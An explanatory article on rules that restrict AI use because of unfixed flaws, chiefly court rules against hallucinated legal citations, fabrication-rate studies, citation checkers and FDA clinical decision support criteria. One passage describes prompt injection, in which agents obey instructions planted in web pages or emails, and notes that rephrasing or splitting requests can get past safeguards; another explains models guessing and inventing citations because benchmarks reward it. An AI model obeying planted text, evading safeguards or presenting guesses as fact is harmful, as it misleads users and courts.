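# Restrictions on AI use because of known, unsolved technical flaws

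## What it means to restrict an AI system because of a flaw nobody has fixed

A deployment restriction is a rule that forbids, narrows or sets conditions on the use of an AI system. Legislatures, courts, customers and the companies that build the systems all make such rules. Some restrictions exist because of a known flaw, meaning a documented way the system fails that had no reliable technical fix when the rule was introduced. One well-known flaw is that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hallucinate, which means they present invented things, such as nonexistent court cases, as fact.

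In November 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, in Denver, posted a rule aimed at AI hallucinations. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite. From the start of 2027 the court can strike a filing that breaks the rule, or dismiss the appeal. The court cannot repair a language model, so it can only decide what people must do before the model's output reaches a judge.

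Engineers have long treated ordinary products the same way. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a Nest Labs smoke and carbon monoxide detector, recalled in 2014, that owners could turn off by waving at it. The company found in testing that people could also turn it off by accident. The paper attributes the danger to the lack of a failsafe, since no sensor can recognise a wave with complete accuracy. A deployment restriction is a similar failsafe, except that it is a rule about using the system rather than a part built into it.

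Flaws are sometimes fixed later, but fixing a flaw does not automatically end the restriction it prompted. A restriction of this kind therefore needs a lifting condition, which states what someone must show, or what must happen, for it to end or loosen.

### Misuse and high stakes are different reasons

Many limits on AI have nothing to do with a flaw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, treats risks from malicious use and risks from malfunctions separately. It defines reliability as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. As a rough test based on these distinctions, a limit is about misuse if the system does what its user wants and the objection is to what the user wants.

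IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Limits Claude Code From Recreating Video Games* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says its programming tool Claude Code should avoid recreating existing games. Independent developers say the rule has blocked projects they consider legitimate. The dispute is about whether Claude should copy games, not how well it does so. Anthropic would therefore have more reason to keep its limit if Claude got better at copying games, whereas a court would have less reason to keep a special rule about AI if models stopped inventing cases.

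Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 that policy debate focused too much on misuse, and that people who worry about what bad actors might do with a system are assuming that it works. They drew on 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology sold as AI, machine learning or data-driven had failed and done harm. Their complaint about neglected failures still holds up, but their view that misuse fears were often premature has aged less well. By early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively using general-purpose AI in their operations.

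The distinction between a flaw and misuse is less clear in a couple of cases. Prompt injection is text placed in a web page, email or file that an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its user's behalf) reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. An attacker writes the text, but this is a flaw because the agent fails its own user. Weak safeguards are harder to classify. The same report notes that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A developer who holds back a model for that reason fears misuse, but the unsolved flaw is in the safeguard, and a better safeguard would remove the reason for holding the model back.

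Other limits depend only on how much is at stake. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose. Under the Act, a system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list, and high-risk systems are subject to duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. These duties apply no matter how accurate the system is.

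In practice, lawmakers combine the two reasons, the technical flaw and the stakes. The Act requires an extra human check for certain systems that identify people from their bodies or faces. The recital explaining this requirement (a recital is a statement of reasons at the front of an EU law), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to the significant consequences for a person of an incorrect match. If matches became near-perfect, only the stakes would remain as a reason for the check, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that was enough.

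### The forms a restriction can take

Restrictions based on a known flaw come in five forms.

- Outright ban. The AI Act forbids emotion recognition at work and in education, and the European Commission's *Recital 44* page gives reasons that are mostly about the technology's failings, among them "limited reliability".
- Approval before use. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes scoring a system for one particular deployment, on risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability, before anyone may run it there.
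- Limits on the conditions of use. A driverless car has operating limits, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may drive (in the trade, the operational design domain).
- A required human check. Under the AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, nobody may act on certain biometric identifications until at least two competent people have separately confirmed them, with an exception for law enforcement.
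- Disclosure or certification. A certification is a signed statement that someone has checked something, for example that every cited case exists. Wang (2025), in *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a federal judge's order in Colorado, requires one with every filing, whether or not the drafters used AI.

A single rule can combine several of these. Wang's order is both a disclosure rule and a human check, because anyone who used AI must also certify that a human reviewed the language it drafted.

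### Three senses of "unsolved"

People call a flaw unsolved when they mean quite different things.

In the strictest sense, an unfixed flaw is one that nobody knows how to fix even in principle. Prompt injection is the clearest current candidate. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by using parameterised queries, which send the database its instructions and the visitor's input separately, so that it never treats the input as an instruction. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, including both the developer's instructions and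 a stranger's email. Training a model to give priority to the developer's words helps, but the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and other text.

David C says there is a good chance that nobody will ever properly mitigate the problem, which is a weaker claim than a proof. Even so, the practical advice is that a system may be a bad place to use a language model if the remaining risk is too great for its security.

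Willison (2025), a programmer who writes often about prompt injection, argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough. He says that parameterised queries work every time when correctly applied, and that nothing people do online with databases would be safe if these queries worked only 99% of the time. The argument is convincing for attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through, but much less so for accidental errors, which nobody is deliberately trying to cause.

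Some critics argue that certain tasks are impossible for any AI system. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, uses the name "Impossible AI" for systems that are claimed to do such tasks, with emotion recognition as a standard example. Raji and colleagues divide these tasks into two kinds. Some are conceptually impossible because there is no plausible link between the data and the thing predicted, as with inferring criminality from a face. Others are practically impossible because the necessary data does not exist. They put many predictive policing tools in the second group, since accurate records of when and where all crimes occur have never existed and never will. These classifications are contested. Sharma cites researchers who accept that emotion recognition is basically valid and think more inclusive development would fix it. If they are right, better engineering could remove the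 reason for a ban, but not if the critics Sharma cites are right.

A second, looser meaning of "unsolved" is that the best systems still fail too often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, places hallucination in this category. Hallucination had generally become less likely, and developers could reduce it further, for example by having a model retrieve documents from an external database before answering, but no combination of methods gave the reliability that critical domains require. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool for drafting emails may be intolerable in one that advises on drug doses, so calling a flaw unsolved in this sense means little without specifying the use and the acceptable error rate. The claim also goes out of date quickly as the newest models change.

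In the third situation, the best systems have improved but the ones people use have not. Raji and colleagues describe a case from 2018, when the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face recognition product on members of the US Congress at its default setting and got 28 false matches with a database of mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a stricter threshold, but at least one of its police customers said it had not known that the default needed changing.

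Something similar may be happening with legal filings. Henderson reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin counted fewer cases with hallucinated citations in 2026 than before, and that Charlotin credits both better models and greater awareness. Yet Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) found that people who filed invented material had most often used chatbots. The tool a lawyer actually used matters to a court, and the score of the year's best model is poor evidence about that tool.

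*Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence*, from Santa Clara County Superior Court in California, defines AI as technology that lets machines reason, learn and act in ways that would typically require human intelligence. This definition is broad enough to include systems with a given flaw, systems without it and systems that nobody has built yet.

For a flaw with no known fix, a rule can accurately name the technology it restricts if the name is narrow enough. Prompt injection comes from how language models work, so a rule about language models covers the right systems, while a rule about "AI" would also cover chess programs. If the problem is that even the best systems fail too often, a rule that names the technology is accurate when it takes effect but becomes less so with every new release. When good and bad systems are in use at the same time, no rule that names the whole technology works, because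 keeping it burdens people who have the good systems, and dropping it once the leading models improve also lifts the restriction on the bad ones. One alternative is a technology-neutral rule, which requires a result, such as accurate citations, whatever tool someone used. It needs no definition of AI and no amendment when the models change.

### Three questions to ask of any such rule

Rules that restrict an AI system because of a flaw vary in how directly they address the flaw. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts legal provisions by whether they target a capability (what a system can do, however people use it), a use (a particular setting, whatever the system can do) or an outcome (a specified harmful result, whatever anyone intended). A flaw does not fit exactly into any of these categories. Wang's order contains two duties. The duty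 to confirm that each cited case exists addresses hallucination directly. The duty to disclose that a lawyer used ChatGPT does not, because a brief can include the disclosure and still cite invented cases. A ban on a use stops the harm in that setting but leaves the flaw in place, which may be the best anyone can do if there is no fix.

Some errors are easier than others to catch when the system is being used. A user can check a legal citation by looking up the case, but a face match is much harder to check. A police force may know its system's false positive rate, the share of cases in which the system reports a match or finding that is not there, and still be unable to tell whether a particular match is false. For a system that infers emotions, there may be no settled right answer to check the output against.

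A human check on an AI system is only as useful as the checker's ability to disagree with it. Raji and colleagues quote officials who heard appeals against an Idaho formula for disability benefits and said they lacked the authority and expertise to question its result. Even qualified people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected the AI's errors less often when correcting took extra effort.

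A restriction of this kind raises the questions of what condition would lift it and who decides when that condition is met. Sharma records a rare written example of such a condition. In early 2024 a group of Democratic members of Congress asked the US Justice Department to stop funding predictive policing unless it was proven not to discriminate and met standards for effectiveness and accuracy. They chose to put the burden of proof on those who want the technology. But "standards for accuracy" doesn't specify a number, and because rare errors take many trials to measure, a usable condition also has to specify how much testing is enough. If Raji and colleagues are right that the necessary crime data will never exist, no tool that depends on it could meet the condition, and the pause would in effect be a permanent ban.

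Who decides whether a flaw has been fixed matters as much as the number. A developer knows its system best but also gains the most from a favourable answer, while a regulator or judge may be unable to run the tests. Many rules do not settle this. Wang's order, which took effect on December 1, 2025, has no end date or condition for ending, so it lasts until the judge withdraws it.

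## Court rules against fabricated citations

Wang's order in Colorado is one of many that American judges have written since 2023, nearly all of them in response to hallucinated citations.

### Why language models invent citations

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)" as an example of a citation to an American court decision. The names are the parties, 997 is the volume in a series of printed court reports, 762 is the page where the decision starts, and 767 is the page that supports the lawyer's point, which lawyers call a pincite. The brackets give the court and the year. The format is so regular that a language model learns it easily, but the numbers are harder to learn because they can't be worked out from the parties' names. A model that has not learned a case's numbers can only guess them, and the result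 looks just like a real citation.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models guess instead of admitting that they don't know. Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. The paper compares producing a valid statement with the easier job of judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can do the judging in a crude way, by accepting every statement to which it assigns a high enough probability. If it misjudges many statements, it must also produce many false ones. The paper proves that

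error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The misjudgement rate comes from a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements that the model could plausibly make, and δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are.

With birthdays, for example, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and δ is usually small after pretraining. No pattern connects a person to a date, so a model whose training text lacks someone's birthday cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones, and the formula guarantees errors. The paper extends an earlier result that sets a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's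 birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three tries. The page numbers of court decisions are arbitrary in the same way, and most decisions are obscure.

Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues think this fails because of how the field grades its models. Most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a model tuned to score well learns never to answer "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess with probability p of being right would score p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive only if the guess is more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks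 to stop penalising uncertainty, because they think a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh the main benchmarks' influence.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" whenever it was unsure, and a model that looks cases up does not need to have memorized them. But legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Those figures include wrong and badly supported answers as well as invented cases, so the rate of invented cases alone was lower.

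### *Mata v. Avianca* and the orders that followed

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a man sued an airline over a knee injury, and his lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel, in Manhattan, sanctioned two lawyers in June 2023 and imposed a $5,000 penalty. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The remark refers to Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who signs a filing vouches that it is supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing it. According to Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, the court found bad faith because the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and then misled the court.

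Castel could punish them without a rule specific to AI. Since then, the dispute has been over whether courts need such a rule to prevent similar cases.

At the end of May 2023, before Castel had ruled, Judge Brantley Starr in Dallas began requiring everyone appearing before him to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of their filings or that anything it drafted would be checked "using print reporters or traditional legal databases, by a human being". Other judges required filers to disclose whether they had used AI and sometimes which tool.

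Christopher Boyko, a federal judge in Ohio, went furthest. Under his *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, no lawyer or self-represented party "may use Artificial Intelligence ('AI') in the preparation of any filing". Violators face penalties up to dismissal of the lawsuit. The order exempts information from legal search engines such as Westlaw and LexisNexis and internet search engines such as Google and Bing.

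Those exemptions now cover tools that can produce fabricated citations. The Guardian reported in November 2026 that a senior crown prosecutor in Britain had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the newspaper's understanding that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Under Boyko's order, a lawyer in Ohio who did the same could argue that the ban did not apply. Legal databases now have the same problem. Vaquill AI describes *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, in which a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool sold by Westlaw. The court said that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies.

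In June 2024, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided against adopting a certification rule for all its appeals. It reminded lawyers that they already had to check their filings, and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse conduct it would otherwise punish. The court acted on that warning in February 2026 in *Fletcher v. Experian*, when it sanctioned a lawyer $2,500 for several hallucinated citations in a reply brief and for evasive answers about them (Coale, 2026, *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*).

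The court in *Fletcher* also observed that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A rule that only requires people to confirm that each case exists will miss these errors.

### How often models invent citations now

Liu and colleagues at Princeton University measured how often ChatGPT fabricates case citations. They collected filings in which courts had found AI hallucinations and inferred the sort of prompt that would have produced them. They gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each had been the default model in the free version, so people without lawyers, and many lawyers, were probably using these models. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener, a free database, and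 in Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its volume and page.

The earliest models fabricated around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with an early version of GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The researchers estimated about a one in a thousand probability that a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o would arise by chance.

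The reason for the rise is unclear. Newer models cite more cases per document, and the cases are less famous. The typical case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o. On Kalai and colleagues' account, models should make more errors when citing obscure cases, but the GPT-4o family cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest error rate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reported that GPT-5 had significantly fewer hallucinations. That could be true in general even if legal citations got worse.

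The best models did far better on a newer test. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions drawn from Thai court decisions and checked every statute section they cited from memory. In the results as of November 13, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, invented 0.2%. Among the weakest models, a version of GLM 5.3 Flash with extra legal training invented 11.1%, and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open model from Nvidia, invented 53.0%. With a search tool, the proprietary models had rates at or near zero.

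Губайловский's Russian news item *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* reports a similar result from Stanford researchers, who found that the newest models almost never cite nonexistent works.

The 0.2% and 6.57% rates come from different tests, so the thirtyfold difference between them doesn't measure how much models have improved. The Thai test counts sections of statutes, which are numbered in order, so a model that guesses "section 420" of a long code will usually land on a section that exists. The test doesn't count that as an invention, even if the section is the wrong one. A guessed case citation has to match a name, a volume and a page all at once, and almost never will. Models in the Thai test answered questions about Thai law, and the best results came from expensive new models, while the Princeton experiment used older, free models to draft American court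 documents. Some of the improvement is surely real, but nobody can say how much without running the new models on the Princeton prompts.

Even a low fabrication rate adds up over a whole brief. If each citation independently has a probability r of being invented, the chance that a brief with 20 citations contains at least one fake is 1 − (1 − r)^20.

| Share of citations invented | Where the rate comes from | Chance of at least one fake in 20 |
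|---|---|---|
| 25% | earliest GPT-3.5, US cases | over 99% |
| 6.57% | GPT-5.1, US cases | 74% |
| 1.23% | best GPT-4o, US cases | 22% |
| 0.2% | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, Thai statutes | 4% |

In practice errors probably cluster, because a model that is weak in a subject will get several citations wrong together. The average number of fakes per brief would stay the same (about 1.3 at GPT-5.1's rate), but fewer briefs would contain any. Longer briefs, however, are more likely to contain a fake. The longest that Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations, and at a fabrication rate of 0.2% it would have an 86% chance of containing one. To keep the risk below 1% for an ordinary brief of 20 citations, a model could fabricate no more than about one citation in 2,000.

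### What courts have caught

The best-known count is a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions worldwide as of late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. Vaquill AI reported 2,184 as of October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gave the total as 2,334 in late November.

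The total can only go up, so the quarterly figures are more informative. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth.

Charlotin may be right that better models explain much of this, but the decline is probably smaller than the figures suggest. If the cases are counted by decision date, 944 of the 2,334 date from before 2026. The database listed only 712 at the end of December 2025, so more than 200 older decisions must have been added later. The counts for the latest quarters will presumably grow in the same way, and if the third quarter's count grew by the same proportion, it would exceed the first quarter's present figure. A decline is plausible given how well the newest models perform, but it is too early to rely on it.

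The database also can't show what share of filings contain fake citations. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), from a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases since January 2023, or about one in 42,000. But most of those 40 million cases may not have involved AI, and nobody knows how many fake citations went unnoticed. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

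The largest sanctions have grown sharply. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the total reached $110,204.38, though dollar figures in the database can include legal fees as well as fines. But in Vaquill AI's count of American cases involving lawyers, the median among cases with a payment was $3,000, which is less than the *Mata* penalty. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and also suspended them from practising before it for six months.

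The share of cases that end in a fine may have fallen. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counted 524 American cases in 2025, with 97 monetary sanctions and 59 referrals for discipline. The count for 2026 up to late July was 668 cases, with 58 monetary sanctions and 21 referrals. Monetary sanctions fell from about 19% of cases to 9%, although some of the 2026 cases may still have been awaiting a penalty.

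The penalty also depends on how the lawyer behaves after being caught. The Fifth Circuit said in *Fletcher* that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. So the sanctions partly punish dishonesty towards the court, which a more accurate model would not prevent.

### Did the disclosure orders fail?

Judges began issuing these orders in 2023. Vaquill AI counted 4 American cases involving lawyers that year, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026. Critics can cite this rise as apparent evidence that the orders have failed.

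This argument is flawed because lawyers' use of AI and the detection of fake citations both increased over the same period. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers also learned what to look for, and Charlotin built automated tools to find the decisions. A rule could have prevented half of all fake citations while the count still rose. Similarly, if the count really is falling in 2026, that doesn't show that the orders worked, because models were improving at the same time.

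A fair test would compare courts that have such orders with similar courts that don't, and nobody appears to have published one. Florida would be a reasonable place to try, since several of its judicial circuits adopted AI orders before June 2026 and others did not. A researcher would need the number of filings and the number of fake citations in each circuit. They would also need to adjust for differences in detection, since a judge who writes an order about fake citations probably looks harder for them.

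Without that comparison, the debate rests mostly on arguments about how the rules are supposed to work. The case against disclosure is fairly strong, because someone who does not look up their cases is unlikely to read a judge's standing orders carefully. Bloomberg Government describes a lawyer sanctioned in a Texas district that already had a standing order against unchecked AI use. Disclosure could still help a judge decide which briefs to examine closely, but only if it separates risky filings from safe ones. Hicks reports that most legal professionals now use general-purpose AI tools at work. If nearly every honest filer discloses AI use, the judge learns very little from the disclosure.

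The case for certification is stronger, because it tells people what to do. Liu and colleagues cite courts that found people without lawyers often did not know AI could make up cases. A form that requires them to confirm that each case exists also warns them that it might not. This warning is probably more useful to a tenant fighting an eviction than to a law firm that already knows about *Mata*.

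### Two withdrawals

Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in the federal court in Chicago, adopted one of the first disclosure orders in 2023. Anyone who used generative AI for research or drafting had to say so in the filing, name the tool and explain how they used it. He dropped the order in 2024. A standing order covers only the judge's own cases, so he could end it without a hearing or any finding about whether the models had improved. Rule 11 still applied to everyone who appeared before him.

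Tying such an order to a model's error rate would be awkward because the rate can rise again. In the Princeton experiment, ChatGPT's default model had its lowest error rate, 1.23%, in mid-2024. A judge who lifted an order because of that rate would have faced one five times as high by the end of 2025.

Florida's withdrawal was much broader and came with a replacement. Several of the state's judicial circuits had required filers to disclose AI use and certify that their documents were accurate. On May 28, 2026, the state's highest court ended all of these requirements. Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) calls the local orders "reasonable and motivated by valid concerns" but objects that they had created a patchwork of duties for people who use courts across the state. From June 15, 2026, Florida's courts could no longer impose such requirements through local orders, policies, or any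 other means. They may still teach people about AI, warn them about sanctions, and control how their own staff use AI.

In place of the local orders, the court amended Rule 2.515, which governs what a person vouches for by signing a filing. The signer now represents that the legal authorities in the filing "exist and are accurately cited". *Rules Round-Up* (Walter, 2026) lists possible sanctions including reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissing the case, and costs and lawyers' fees. The court made the change on its own initiative without first publishing it for comment, so it allowed 75 days for comments afterwards.

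A rule against fabricated citations applies regardless of the technology used, so nobody has to decide whether a search engine's AI summary counts. It needs no condition for lifting it, because courts will apply it less often if models stop inventing cases. It also leaves judges with almost nothing to guess about, since they can check whether a case exists but usually cannot check how someone wrote a brief. Vaquill AI found that only 117 of 587 American entries involving lawyers included the tool's name.

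Because Florida's rule applies whether or not AI was used, it also covers ordinary human mistakes. While testing their software on appellate briefs from 2012 to 2021, Liu and colleagues found more than ten citation errors made by people, such as "587 U.S. 460" for "567 U.S. 460". Each of these would breach the rule as worded, so judges have to treat typing errors differently from invented cases. It is also unclear whether "accurately cited" covers only the case's name and number or also requires that the case support the lawyer's point.

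### Links, copies and automatic checks

Courts could also require every citation to include a working hyperlink to the decision. The filer would have to find the decision to link to it, and the judge could confirm with one click that it exists. This seems better than a signed promise, which a careless person can sign without checking anything. The main obstacle is that free databases are incomplete. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from appellate briefs that predate ChatGPT and could not find 2,854 of them, about 10%, in CourtListener. Most of those were citations to Westlaw or Lexis, which charge for access. A strict hyperlink rule would therefore need an exception for paid sources, or it would penalise people for citing real cases.

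Courts could also require filers to attach a copy of each decision. The lawyers in *Mata* submitted purported copies that ChatGPT had also written. The requirement still has some value, because those fakes were detected when examined, and a lawyer who submits a forged opinion will find it hard to claim a mere oversight. But it would be burdensome for briefs with hundreds of citations, and the judge would still have to compare the copies with a trustworthy source.

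The most ambitious option is software that checks every citation automatically. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark for this, LePhantomCite, with 1,300 short passages. They took 1,000 from real appellate briefs, planting errors in half of them, and adapted the other 300 from an earlier collection of AI-written case summaries. They gave several models tools for searching legal databases and the web. OpenAI's GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors (its recall), but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an error (its precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 55.0%. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.8, had a better F1 score of 68.8% because it raised fewer false alarms, but it found only 62.8% of the errors.

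| Kind of error | Share found by GPT-5 | Share found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name does not match the citation | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Case misdescribed | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers' fake citations named court reports that do not exist. A chatbot's fake usually names a real series of reports, which makes it harder to spot.

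False alarms are the bigger difficulty. When a genuine citation was missing from CourtListener, GPT-5 wrongly flagged it 25% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, 65.9% of the time. If about 10% of genuine citations are missing, GPT-5 would wrongly flag two or three in every hundred for that reason alone. That may be acceptable if the filer used GPT-5.1, which invents six or seven citations in every hundred. If the filer's model invents only 0.2%, more than nine out of ten flags would be false. As the models that write briefs improve, a larger share of this kind of checker's flags would be false, and court clerks may start to ignore them. Clerks could also trust a clean result too much, which is automation bias.

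A sensible compromise would be to automate only the easiest part, checking whether a case exists, which needs no language model. Hicks describes a free service from the Free Law Project, the non-profit behind CourtListener, that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million in its database and lists those it cannot find. A court could run this on each filing as it arrives and ask the filer to supply whatever is missing. Someone would still have to read the cases to see whether they support the argument. Hicks also points to research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. In the same research, they sometimes conceded points that their client did not need to give up, which no citation check would detect.

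### People without lawyers

Most people caught with fake citations are not lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill AI counted, 885 involved people representing themselves. Self-representation is common in state courts, where about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed each year involve at least one person without a lawyer, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026). In New York's eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer.

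These people may also get worse answers from the same model. Lou and Shin point out that legal benchmarks use tidy questions prepared by experts, while people without legal training tend to bury the important facts or leave them out. In one experiment they cite, models filled in missing details without saying so 41.1% of the time. In another, training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should. A model's score on a legal benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how often it will mislead a tenant, and a court that relaxed its rules because of such scores could be relaxing them for people who get less reliable answers than the scores suggest.

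Boyko's ban applies to people without lawyers as well as to lawyers, but a lawyer who gives up ChatGPT still has Westlaw and a legal education. Disclosure rules are easy to follow but don't help people without lawyers find mistakes. Florida's rule requires accurate citations from everyone, including people who cannot afford the databases that lawyers use to check them. Liu and colleagues note that commercial providers can charge up to $100 for a single query. They worry that if sanctions keep rising while checking stays expensive, people without lawyers will give up on AI, even though courts have said this group has the most to gain from it.

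Free access to case law is therefore as important as the wording of any rule. Canada has a single free public database, CanLII, with generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001. One Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a case cited by AI exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". In the United States, the main free database is missing about a tenth of genuine citations, so a judge cannot assume that a simple search is enough.

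## US medical device guidance on clinical decision support

When software puts a patient's risk of a heart attack at 30%, the doctor can't check that figure the way a judge can look up a doubtful citation, because the heart attack hasn't happened and may never. The doctor can only examine the basis for the figure: which measurements went into it, how the developer tested the method, and whether this patient resembles the people in those tests.

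US law uses that kind of examination to decide which medical software needs oversight. Clinical decision support is software that helps people prevent, diagnose or treat disease, for example by warning of drug allergies or suggesting diagnoses. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices and can require clearance or approval before a company sells one, but software outside the definition can go on sale without FDA review. For software inside it, the restriction is a requirement for approval before use, which a company meets for its own product by satisfying the FDA.

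### The four criteria

Software must meet all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to avoid regulation as a device. The FDA explains how it interprets them in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), so that companies know what to expect.

1. Input. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
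2. Medical information. It displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or general medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. Recommendations to a professional. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Independent review. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

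The first two criteria classify software by the data it uses. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern is a device. The FDA has regulated such software for many years, regardless of its error rate.

Under the third criterion, the FDA accepts a list of treatment options, even a ranked one, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". Software that advises patients or their carers always fails this criterion, because the law refers only to healthcare professionals.

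The fourth criterion deals most directly with a known flaw. The FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also alert the doctor when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. One example in the guidance, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) transcribes in full, is a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The program is a device because its developer hasn't properly disclosed the inputs, the make-up of the training data or the variables that most influenced the result, even though it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and the doctor has plenty of time to consider the options.

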